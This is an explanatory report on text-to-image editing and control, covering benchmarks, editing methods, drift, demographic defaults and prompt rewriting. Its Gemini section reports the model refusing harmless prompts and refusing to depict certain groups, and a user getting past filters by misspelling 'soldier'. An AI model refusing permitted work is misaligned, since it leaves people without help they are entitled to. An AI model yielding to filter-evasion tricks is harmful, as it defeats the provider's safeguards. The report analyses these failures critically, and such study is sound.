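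*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 11 models on 2,390 tasks, such as combining people and objects from different photos or transferring a hairstyle. Gemini 3 Pro judged the pictures by answering yes-or-no questions about each one. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers for five of the models. "Restraint" means not changing things the user didn't ask to change.

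| Model | Prompt following | Consistency with references | Restraint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 88.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 91.2 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 56.8 | 77.5 |
| FLUX.2 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 47.7 | 46.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |

GPT-Image-2 followed prompts as well as its predecessor, GPT-Image-1.5, but was more consistent and changed much less of what it should have left alone. The trade-off is therefore much weaker in the best current models than in the methods of 2022 and 2023. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human majorities on 85% of the questions. That agreement is high enough to establish the large gap between the closed and open models, but the gap of under four points between the top two models is less certain. The test didn't include GPT-Image-2.5 or 2.6.

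On tasks that transfer attributes such as pose or make-up, average scores were about 11 points lower with four reference photos than with two. The four-photo tasks were different from the two-photo tasks, so some of the drop may come from their content rather than the number of photos. Models often did better when taking several elements from one photo than from separate photos. Zheng and colleagues suggest that separate photos make the token sequence longer and the composition harder.

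Users can easily spot the failures with four references. In *AutoRef*'s (2026) tests, models often left out a subject, drew it twice, put it in the wrong place or pasted it in unnaturally. Even Nano Banana Pro produced a pasted-looking result in one of the published examples. *AutoRef* put a small FLUX.2 model with 4 billion parameters inside an automated agent system. This combination beat every open model in the comparison and came close to GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, which suggests that the gap between open and closed models can be narrowed without a larger generator.

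## Control by editing a finished image

Editing lets a user respond to a picture instead of anticipating it in a prompt. Suppose the red cube looks right but the sphere under it is too dark. The user could add "light" to the prompt and generate again, but even with the same seed the new picture might have a worse cube. An edit can change only the sphere. This is useful because current models often draw most of a long prompt correctly and get one element wrong, but it only works if the editor preserves the rest of the picture.

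### Repainting a region

In inpainting, the user marks part of a picture with a mask and describes what should appear there. An ordinary diffusion model can do this without further training. After each denoising step, the software restores the area outside the mask from the original picture, with the right amount of noise added:

$$x_t \leftarrow m\,x_t + (1-m)\bigl(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon\bigr)$$

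Here $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. The network receives only a noisy version of the surroundings, so early on it has little information about what the new content must match. Nichol and colleagues noted that this can leave visible artifacts at the edges. For GLIDE, they erased random regions of training pictures and trained the model to fill them in. The network received the remaining pixels without noise, along with the mask, through four extra input channels whose weights started at zero. GLIDE could then add objects with plausible shadows and reflections.

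A mask limits how far an edit can spread, but the user has to know where the change should end. If a user masks a blue sphere and turns it green, its reflection on a table outside the mask will stay blue.

SDEdit, a method from 2021, needs no mask. It adds noise to the picture up to some step $t$, as in training, and then denoises it with a new prompt. A larger $t$ lets more of the picture change. With a little noise, the layout and most of the colours survive, and the model can only redo fine texture. With a lot of noise, the model can turn the sphere into a vase but may also move the cube. Software for Stable Diffusion typically offers this control as a "strength" between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.6, a 50-step process skips the first 20 steps and runs the remaining 30.

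SDEdit adds the same amount of noise everywhere in the image, so it is poorly suited to changing a single object. Enough noise to erase the sphere's blue will also erase the scratches on the cube.

### Reusing attention maps

Prompt-to-Prompt, a method that Google researchers published in 2022, preserves the layout by copying the model's attention maps. As described earlier, these maps record where each word of the prompt affects the picture. To replace the sphere with a vase, the software generates two pictures from the same starting noise, one with the old prompt and one with the new. At each step up to a chosen point, it replaces the second picture's cross-attention maps with those of the first:

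$$A_t^{\text{used}} = \begin{cases} A_t^{\text{old}} & \text{in the early steps} \\ A_t^{\text{new}} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The cells that attended to "sphere" now attend to "vase", so the vase appears in the sphere's place. Switching later preserves more of the old shape, so the vase may look unusually round. If the user adds words instead, the software copies the maps only for the words that both prompts share. It can also multiply one word's map by a number, for example to make a "fluffy" toy more or less fluffy.

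This is simple for a picture the model has just generated, because the software has the starting noise. For a photograph, the software must first find noise from which the model would reproduce the photo, a process called inversion. A common version, null-text inversion, also adjusts the vector for the empty prompt until the reconstruction matches the photo. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) lists times of 18 seconds for null-text inversion, 3.4 seconds for Prompt-to-Prompt alone and 2.1 seconds for InstructPix2Pix, which doesn't need inversion.

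### InstructPix2Pix

InstructPix2Pix, also from 2022, lets the user write a command such as "make the sphere green" instead of describing the finished picture. Training it required many examples, each containing a picture, an instruction and the edited result. Few existed at the time, so its developers at Berkeley generated them in two stages.

The researchers first wrote edits for 700 captions by hand and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Given "photograph of a girl riding a horse", for instance, GPT-3 could produce the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". It generated more than 450,000 such examples. Stable Diffusion then generated a picture for each caption, and Prompt-to-Prompt kept the two pictures in each pair similar. The right amount of similarity depends on the edit, so the researchers generated 100 pairs per example with different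 settings and used CLIP to select pairs in which the pictures had changed in the same way as the captions.

The trained model receives the original picture through extra input channels and has two guidance scales, $s_I$ for the picture and $s_T$ for the instruction:

$$e = e_{\text{none}} + s_I\,(e_{\text{image}} - e_{\text{none}}) + s_T\,(e_{\text{both}} - e_{\text{image}})$$

The first of the three predictions uses neither input, the second uses only the picture, and the third uses both the picture and the instruction. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one value, the common settings $s_I = 1.5$ and $s_T = 7.5$ give $0.2 + 0.15 + 0.75 = 1.1$. Raising $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the original, while raising $s_T$ makes the edit stronger. If an instruction has no visible effect, the user can raise $s_T$ or lower $s_I$.

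The training pairs also limited what InstructPix2Pix could learn. They were made with Prompt-to-Prompt, which is good at preserving a layout and so produces few good examples of objects changing places. The model struggled with commands such as "swap their positions".

### Instruction editing in current models

Newer editors are trained on better image pairs and can refer to the original in more detail. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs released in 2025, adds the original picture's tokens to its sequence, as other models do with reference photos. An offset in the position codes distinguishes these tokens from those of the new picture. The same model can change a jacket's colour or draw its wearer in a new scene. The company warned at release that long editing sessions could introduce visual artifacts.

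Qwen-Image-Edit encodes the original image twice. Its language model identifies what the scene contains and what the instruction refers to, which helps with requests like "remove the cup nearest the window". A separate image encoder captures the scene's appearance, which helps preserve details such as the window during the edit.

In conversations that use the GPT Image models, a language model decides whether to edit the existing image or generate a new one, and OpenAI lets developers force either choice. If the developer doesn't force an edit, "make it more cheerful" could produce a different scene when the user only wanted brighter colours.

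### OpenAI's tools from September and November 2026

ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on September 8, lets users place comments directly on a picture. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, a user clicks on an object, types something like "change this to blue" and taps Send. The user doesn't have to describe which of several vases to change, for example. ChatGPT also saves each edit as a separate file, so a bad edit doesn't have to affect earlier versions. The same release added the Sketch tool, and users can still upload reference photos. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found the editing tools compelling because they allow precise changes without relying only on words.

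OpenAI offers developers two variants, recommending Flare for fast everyday work and Sunburst where editing precision matters most. Version 2.6, from November 4, keeps both and adds animated GIFs and a complexity setting. OpenAI suggests low complexity for focused edits, such as changing a sign, but the setting defaults to high, so developers may need to lower it for such edits.

Developers can also mark an object on a transparent overlay. In OpenAI's example, a red circle surrounds a striped vase in a kitchen. The developer asks for a cobalt blue vase and tells the model to leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged and remove the circle. The model has to interpret the circle as part of its instructions, so the circle doesn't prevent it from changing other parts of the image.

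OpenAI says version 2.5 is better at changing only what the user requested, and that successive edits build on earlier ones "without degrading image quality over time". It also says generation takes up to 50% less time than with Images 2.0. For version 2.6, OpenAI claims another 50% gain in speed, with Flare taking as little as six seconds at low quality. The September announcement supports the claims about editing with demonstration videos and customer testimonials, not measurements. None of the benchmarks below tested either version.

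### How precise the edits are

Many edits have no single correct result, which makes them hard to score. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, avoided this problem by generating pictures of simple shapes with exactly one right answer for each instruction, such as moving a triangle a set distance. Their 1,920 problems cover 20 operations. A program compares every pixel with the correct picture and computes

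$$\text{score} = \frac{C}{C + W + U}$$

where $C$ is the number of pixels the model changed correctly, $W$ is the number it should have changed but got wrong, and $U$ is the number it should have left alone but altered. Suppose an edit should change 10,000 pixels of a picture with about a million. If the model gets 8,000 right and also alters 10,000 others, its score is $8{,}000 / (8{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 10{,}000) = 40\%$, even though 99% of the background is intact.

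| Editor | All 20 operations | Removing a shape | Recolouring | Moving a shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 17.1 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 16.3 | 50.6 | 29.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 6.7 | 31.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 4.6 | 21.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext dev | 3.9 | 24.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Xu and colleagues average each score over 11 colour tolerances, the strictest of which accepts only an exact match. An edit that satisfies a casual viewer can therefore score badly, so these percentages don't mean that Nano Banana 2 fails five edits out of six. The scores matter most for work such as charts and brand graphics, where a slightly wrong colour or position is an error. On a companion test of chart editing, the models' scores correlated strongly with their PaintBench scores ($R^2 = 0.91$). Small targets, crowded scenes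 and striped backgrounds made the models less accurate.

*EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests editing on 572 ordinary photos, with three successive edits to each. The nine types of edit include removing objects, changing materials and replacing text. An object detector checks whether objects are present, how many there are and where they are, and a model that answers questions about pictures checks the rest. This combination agreed with human ratings 81.3% of the time. A separate score measures how closely the background and unedited objects match the original photo.

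Seedream 4.0, from ByteDance, had the best overall balance among the 16 editors. GPT-Image-1 followed instructions very well but ranked near the bottom for preserving the rest of the picture. GPT-Image-1.5 was clearly better at preserving it.

### Unrequested changes

Most of these editors generate the whole picture again. They have to reproduce the parts that should stay the same from an encoded copy, so small errors there are likely even when the edit itself succeeds. Xu and colleagues found that the models commonly changed more than the instruction required.

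Some unrequested changes make a picture more attractive. When Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-Image-1 to "Change the background to a library", it also beautified the picture, while FLUX.1 Kontext max stayed closer to the original. Models that predict human preferences tend to give beautified pictures higher scores, so Chen and colleagues left visual quality out of their overall score. A developer who used such a preference model to choose an editor could end up with one that retouches customers' faces when the user hasn't requested it.

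In other cases the editor replaces nearly everything. *Seeing the Edit* (2026), a paper on detecting edited photos, reports that Qwen-Image-Edit followed instructions as closely as Nano Banana did, but that it regenerated the scene for a few prompts instead of editing it. Most of the picture then differed from the original.

In *GEditBench v2* (2026), a judge model compares two edited pictures with the original and picks the one with fewer or less severe unintended changes. This can rank two editors but doesn't measure how much either one altered the original. Chen and colleagues caution that such models often overlook subtle, local changes.

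### Drift over repeated edits

Each edit after the first starts from the editor's own output, including any errors. Developers usually train editors on clean pictures, so the input becomes less like the training data with each edit. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) show this with FLUX.2 klein, a fast open-weight editor. They followed each of five edits with two instructions to "keep the image as is". Over the 15 steps, the picture lost fine fur texture and its colours shifted strongly.

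A simple model shows why the number of edits matters. Suppose each edit adds an error of at most $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $K$ edits, the total error is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1})$$

For ten edits, this is about $4.5\,\delta$ when $L = 0.8$, $10\,\delta$ when $L = 1$ and $26\,\delta$ when $L = 1.2$. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* uses a bound on drift to explain why repeated edits often fail with strong guidance or a lot of added noise. It suggests that trained instruction editors may be more stable because they shrink existing differences, though sometimes with weaker fine spatial control.

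Three edits were enough to expose the problem in Chen and colleagues' test. Qwen-Image-Edit did well on the first but got much worse at the later ones, and some editors' pictures changed in brightness from turn to turn. Dorfman and colleagues extended the test to ten local edits on each of 252 photos. A judge model rated the final pictures from 1 to 5:

| Editor | Image quality | Consistency with the original | Following instructions |
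|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 2.73 | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| FLUX.2 klein with pixel copying | 2.90 | 3.32 | 3.29 |
| ACEdit | 3.19 | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| ACEdit with the original as an extra input | 3.46 | 4.08 | 2.80 |

The pixel-copying method, from an earlier editor called Emu Edit, restores any pixel that has changed only slightly. This preserves the background fairly well but can also bring back traces of things the user removed. After ten objects were removed from a picture of a garage, pale, blocky patches remained on the wall.

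ACEdit fine-tunes FLUX.2 klein on chains of ten edits to its own outputs. A second, frozen editor provides the training signal, using the clean original and all the instructions so far, so accumulated errors don't affect its guidance. When the researchers gave this second editor the damaged intermediate picture as well, consistency fell to 2.81, below that of the unmodified model. The training used only 96 synthetic pictures and took about 4.4 hours on one GPU. Dorfman and colleagues designed both the method and the test. The test chains are the same length as the training chains, so it's less certain how well ACEdit handles much longer sessions.

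In the last row of the table, the editor was shown the original image each time. This improved consistency, but the model undid earlier edits. In one example, a stool that the user had turned yellow on the third edit was blue again by the sixth. Ordinary ACEdit had a similar failure when a request to make a hiker smile also removed the sunglasses added in an earlier edit.

Drift can be hard to notice from one edit to the next. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that unedited areas gradually take on the generator's preferred texture and style, even though each picture looks realistic. For several systems, a common similarity score rose over successive edits. The researchers suspect that re-rendering the whole picture disrupts the step that separates edited from unedited pixels, which makes the background seem better preserved than it is. *MTEdit* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 chains of eight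 edits and measures visual drift separately. Once an edit fails, later edits in the chain get no credit because they build on a picture that is already wrong.

Dorfman and colleagues found that quality can hold up over a long session when users repeatedly replace the subject and background, because little has to be kept from one image to the next. Users who want to preserve most of a photo can return to the original and request all their changes at once. This keeps errors from accumulating, but the model then has to follow a longer instruction and may miss part of it.

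## What the system adds when the prompt is silent

When an image-editing model makes an unwanted change, the user can find it by comparing the result with the original. An image generated from a short prompt has no original, so it is much harder to tell what the system added. Some additions come from the model's learned tendencies, and others from software the provider uses to process the prompt before it reaches the model.

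### Who appears by default

A prompt for "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but a realistic picture has to show them. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues measured such defaults in DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They had each system draw people in 146 professions, using prompts such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician". For that prompt, they collected 210 pictures per system.

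An invented person has no gender or ethnicity to look up, and the researchers didn't want to assign labels themselves. So they generated another 2,040 pictures from prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity, then used software to sort these into 24 groups of similar pictures. In some groups, many of the pictures came from prompts containing the word "woman". The table compares the percentage of profession pictures that fell into those groups with the percentage of women among US workers.

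| Professions, ranked by share of women | Women among US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 roughly matched the workforce's gender balance in the most male and most female professions but showed too few women in the mixed ones. DALL-E 2 showed too few women across all professions. The groups only roughly approximate how a viewer would see each picture, so the large gaps between systems are more reliable than the exact percentages.

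Newer models also have strong defaults, but not always the same ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, adding only the word "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in all, and face-analysis software estimated the gender, race and age of the person shown. The table gives the percentage classified as men.

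| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

The software classified 96.9% of the people in GPT's pictures and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. It classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. The race figures are less certain than the gender figures, because a separate measurement of skin colour found many medium tones in Gemini's pictures. Balestri suggests that blush and other make-up explain part of this difference.

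If GPT Image 1.5 draws a man for "an individual", that picture is a correct response to the prompt. A skew toward men is a property of the whole set of pictures, so a provider's check on each finished picture can't detect it, however good the check is. A system that drew men half the time would produce ten men in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that drew them 92% of the time would do so in 43% of attempts. Ten pictures can therefore reveal a very strong default, but not one of 64%, because the share of men in ten pictures from a balanced system typically varies by about 16 percentage points. With 400 pictures, it varies by only 2.5 points.

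### How DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts

Providers have tried to change these defaults without retraining the model. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) recounts that in July 2022, OpenAI announced a change "applied at the system level" to make the people in DALL-E's images more diverse when users didn't specify race or gender. *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* (Salvaggio, 2023) reports that researchers Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence that the system was inserting words into prompts. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether this affected their DALL-E 2 results.

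According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT passed each request to GPT-4, which wrote the prompt that DALL·E 3 received. GPT-4 added detail to vague requests. It also enforced policy by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically.

In early tests, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then changed GPT-4's instructions for rewriting prompts so that it would describe a wider range of people. This raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts matched what OpenAI wanted. Having a second language model revise the prompts again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the simpler version to balance speed, performance and user experience.

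OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. Even when rewriting worked as intended, it could add a lot. In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" becomes an 86-word prompt with a sunset, parks and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier, so a user who wanted a grey morning would have to specify it.

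The rewriting also added diversity inconsistently. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL-E 3 and read the language model's rewritten prompts. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt could begin "A diverse group", although slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a diverse group. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. For "a successful person", the rewriting added a tailored suit and a city office, but all 20 rewritten prompts left out ethnicity, gender and age. The image model supplied these, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

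### Replacing one default with another

Users can ask for diversity themselves, with similarly uneven results. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) had five models draw five occupations, first with a plain prompt and then with added diversity instructions. The share of women among Grok-2's chief executives rose from 0% to 100%, and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses changed from all white to all Black. FLUX.1's pictures changed less, and inconsistently. Each result comes from only ten pictures, but a change from none to all is too large to be chance.

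A model that handles each request separately has no record of what it drew for the last one, so it could draw a Black nurse every time and still follow the instruction. To get variety across requests, software has to choose the characteristics at random, or the model has to generate the pictures as a set.

Prompt rewriting by providers may have replaced defaults in the same way. With plain prompts in this test, 70% of the chief executives DALL-E 3 generated were women and 80% were Asian. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) also found that DALL-E favoured women. They observed OpenAI changing prompts and suggest that this may be the reason.

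### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks later. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini added its own interpretation to each request and sent the result to Imagen 2, which generated the pictures.

Users began posting historically inaccurate pictures made by Gemini. For "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", it showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. A prompt for a pope produced pictures of an Indian woman and a Black man. On 21 February, a user posted the results of a prompt for a German soldier in 1943, which misspelled "soldier" to get past the filters. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate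 people*, the pictures appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Users also complained that Gemini refused to depict white people.

Google paused the feature the next day. A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

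This explains both sets of complaints but not what the system added to the prompts. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding terms to them, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Alternatively, Gemini might have generated more pictures than it displayed and moved those with darker-skinned people to the front. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

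It is also unclear how widespread the problem was. Shortly before the pause, a reporter at the newspaper asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a gay couple and three other kinds of people, and it drew white people each time. The intervention seems to have been too strong for some historical prompts and too weak for some ordinary ones.

Quartz reported that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing. That is plausible, because testers could have spotted the error from one picture of a female pope, whereas they would need many pictures to detect a skewed default. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better testing and launch procedures, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

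Balestri's results suggest that by January 2026 no such intervention was producing much variety in images made through Google's developer interface. The Gemini app could behave differently, because its chatbot may still reword the prompt.

### Planning before drawing

The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, can search the web and plan before generating an image, as well as rewrite the prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the mode can produce up to eight pictures from one prompt, keep characters and objects consistent between them, and check its output. At launch, only paying subscribers could use it. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones.

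Web search lets the system add facts as well as style. The image model's knowledge ends in December 2025, so it needs search to depict later events or products accurately. Added facts are useful in infographics and teaching materials, but an error such as a wrong date in a chart is more serious than an unwanted stylistic detail such as a sunset.

Google's closest counterpart is Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* describes Google's model as combining image generation with analysis, and OpenAI's release as an attempt to catch up.

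Models can also add facts they learned in training. An example prompt in OpenAI's guide to GPT-Image-2.6 describes an outdoor crowd in Bethel, New York, on 16 August 1969 without mentioning the Woodstock festival, so the model has to infer it from the place and date. The guide tells users to check the clothing and surroundings for accuracy. For slides, it advises checking every number, including any percentage the model adds.

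OpenAI doesn't let developers request a summary of GPT-Image-2.6's reasoning. When a system rewrites a prompt, someone can at least compare the new version with the original. Without a similar record of the reasoning, a developer who finds an unexpected percentage on a slide can't tell where it came from.

### What would satisfy both sides

The main argument for these additions is that something has to fill the gaps in a prompt. The model's defaults, which reflect training data scraped largely from American and European websites, are no more neutral than a rewritten prompt. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* adds that a chatbot often lacks information about who is using it or what they expect, so offering several kinds of people raises the chance that one picture suits the user. Rewriting also lets a provider remove a politician's name from a prompt and deliver a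 harmless picture instead of refusing.

Salvaggio objects mainly to the secrecy. After a refusal, users know they have reached a limit, but after a silent change they have to guess why the picture is wrong. He calls these silent changes "shadow prompting", as when the system replaces Kim Jong Un's name with "world leader". They also prevent researchers from discovering the model's biases. He accepts that some changes help, such as replacing a living artist's name with a description of the style, but doubts that swapping one stereotypical doctor for another achieves much. Mitchell would rather correct the training data, though the newspaper notes that this costs more than adding a rule afterwards.

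As Salvaggio acknowledges, secrecy has one advantage, because people can't easily work around a change to their prompt if they don't know about it. That is a reason to keep some safety rules private, but not to hide additions such as a sunset or a "diverse group". Microsoft always returned the rewritten prompt to developers using DALL-E 3, even though the rewriting also included its safety guidance.

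Disclosure therefore seems compatible with most of the reasons for rewriting. A service could show all users, not only developers, the final prompt with the added words highlighted, and tell them when it had removed something for policy reasons. It could also let them edit or turn off additions made for style or variety while keeping the safety rules in force. Google already lets developers turn rewriting on or off. Microsoft offered no such setting for DALL-E 3, and OpenAI's current guide to its image tool doesn't list one.

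The model's defaults remain even when prompt rewriting is switched off. For an open prompt such as "a person walking a dog", a service could offer pictures of different people, which is easier when it can generate eight at once. For a pope or a soldier of 1943, it would have to keep to the historical setting unless the user asked otherwise. Outside researchers would also need access to the image model without any rewriting, because an audit like Balestri's can't separate the model's defaults from what the provider adds.

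## How closely people can steer a model

Most of the tests described so far give a model a fixed prompt and score the picture. In practice, a user starts with an aim, puts it into words, looks at the result and tries again. Three studies have measured how much control this process gives people, and copyright offices and courts have had to decide the same question case by case.

### What a model can make and what a user can get

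There are two reasons why a user might end up with a disappointing picture. The model may be unable to make a better one, or it may be able to but the user can't get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let $r(x)$ be the value of picture $x$ to the user, $S$ the set of pictures the model can produce, and $h$ the picture the user ends up with. Then

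$$\max_{x} r(x) - r(h) = \underbrace{\max_{x} r(x) - \max_{x \in S} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose a user would give the ideal picture of the cube and sphere 10 points, the best picture the model could make 8, and the picture they got 5. The producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3. More training might close the producibility gap, while closing the steerability gap might need a different interface. Both gaps matter, because a model that could make only one picture would have no steerability gap but would be nearly useless.

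Normally nobody knows what the user wants or the best picture the model can make. The researchers solved this by using a picture the model had already made as the goal. They generated it from a random caption, showed a participant the picture but not the caption, and gave them five tries to reproduce it with the same model. Since the model can make that picture, any remaining difference is part of the steerability gap.

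277 people tried to produce 554 goal images with 10 models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and two of FLUX. Other people then rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with only 10%. Larger versions of a model did only slightly better than smaller ones.

Practice didn't help much either. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no improvement. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash, a model from Luma Labs.

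The participants' wording was only part of the problem. Judges also compared each prompt with the goal and with the resulting picture. In 54% of first attempts, the prompt described the goal better than it described the picture. By the fifth attempt this had risen to 62%, which is consistent with people continuing to add details that the models left out.

The test is strict in that participants didn't know the seed behind the goal image, so even the original caption would usually have given them a different picture. Letting people choose seeds didn't significantly change their scores. Forcing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to use the goal image's seed made it easier to steer but reduced the range of pictures it could make.

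### Rewriting prompts blind

Participants' best attempts scored 23% higher than their first on DreamSim, a program that imitates human judgements of similarity. This doesn't show that they learned, because the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even if the person learns nothing.

Vafa and colleagues tested how much of the gain came just from having more tries. They gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt, without the goal or any of the pictures, and asked for more detailed variations. The best resulting picture achieved 52% of the human improvement when GPT-4o made as many rewrites as the participant had, and 87% when it made 20.

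The researchers treat this as an estimate of improvement by chance. The estimate may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o was adding detail, and longer descriptions may help even when the added details are guesses. Still, people who could see both the goal and their own mistakes improved only about twice as much as GPT-4o, which was given neither.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting

Vafa and colleagues then tried a different interface. The user writes one prompt, and the system shows the resulting picture with two variations. The user picks a variation or keeps the current picture, and the system suggests two more. The user only has to recognize a better picture, not describe it.

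The system makes each variation by adding random numbers to the starting noise and the prompt's vectors. If the change is too small, the options look alike, and if it is too large, the user loses earlier progress. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to set the size of the change based on the round and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. They trained with a simulated user that always chose the picture closest to the goal, as measured by DreamSim.

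In a test, 500 people used the interface with Stable Diffusion 1.4, working with ordinary pictures and geometric tile patterns, which are especially hard to describe. The table gives the average gain in DreamSim similarity from the first picture to the last, and how often the last picture was better.

| Method | Ordinary pictures: gain | Last picture better | Tile patterns: gain | Last picture better |
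|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

In both tests, the gain from trained variations was more than twice the gain from rewriting. The exact ratio is uncertain because the standard error on the 0.025 is 0.010. DreamSim was also used both to train the system and to score it, although the choices in the test came from real people. The larger limitation is the model, which dates from 2022 and follows prompts poorly. Choosing pictures might help less with a model that responds well to rewritten prompts.

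### How users adapt to a better model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the benefit of a better model depends on its users. In December 2023 they gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. The 15 targets came from stock-photo sites, so the model might not have been able to make them, unlike the goals in the previous study. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth.

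The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting each prompt. OpenAI's developer interface rewrote DALL-E 3 prompts by default, so for the second group the researchers added a hidden instruction not to rewrite the prompts. This prevented most but not all of the rewriting. To reduce the effect of luck, they generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target.

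People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was about the same, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3:

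| Prompts written for | Pictures made by | Gain over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |

The better model accounts for 51% of the total gain, and the change in people's prompts accounts for the other 49%. The longer prompts did little for DALL-E 2, apparently because it couldn't use the extra detail. The split is less precise than it looks, because the prompting effect's p-value of 0.024 implies a margin of error almost as large as the effect.

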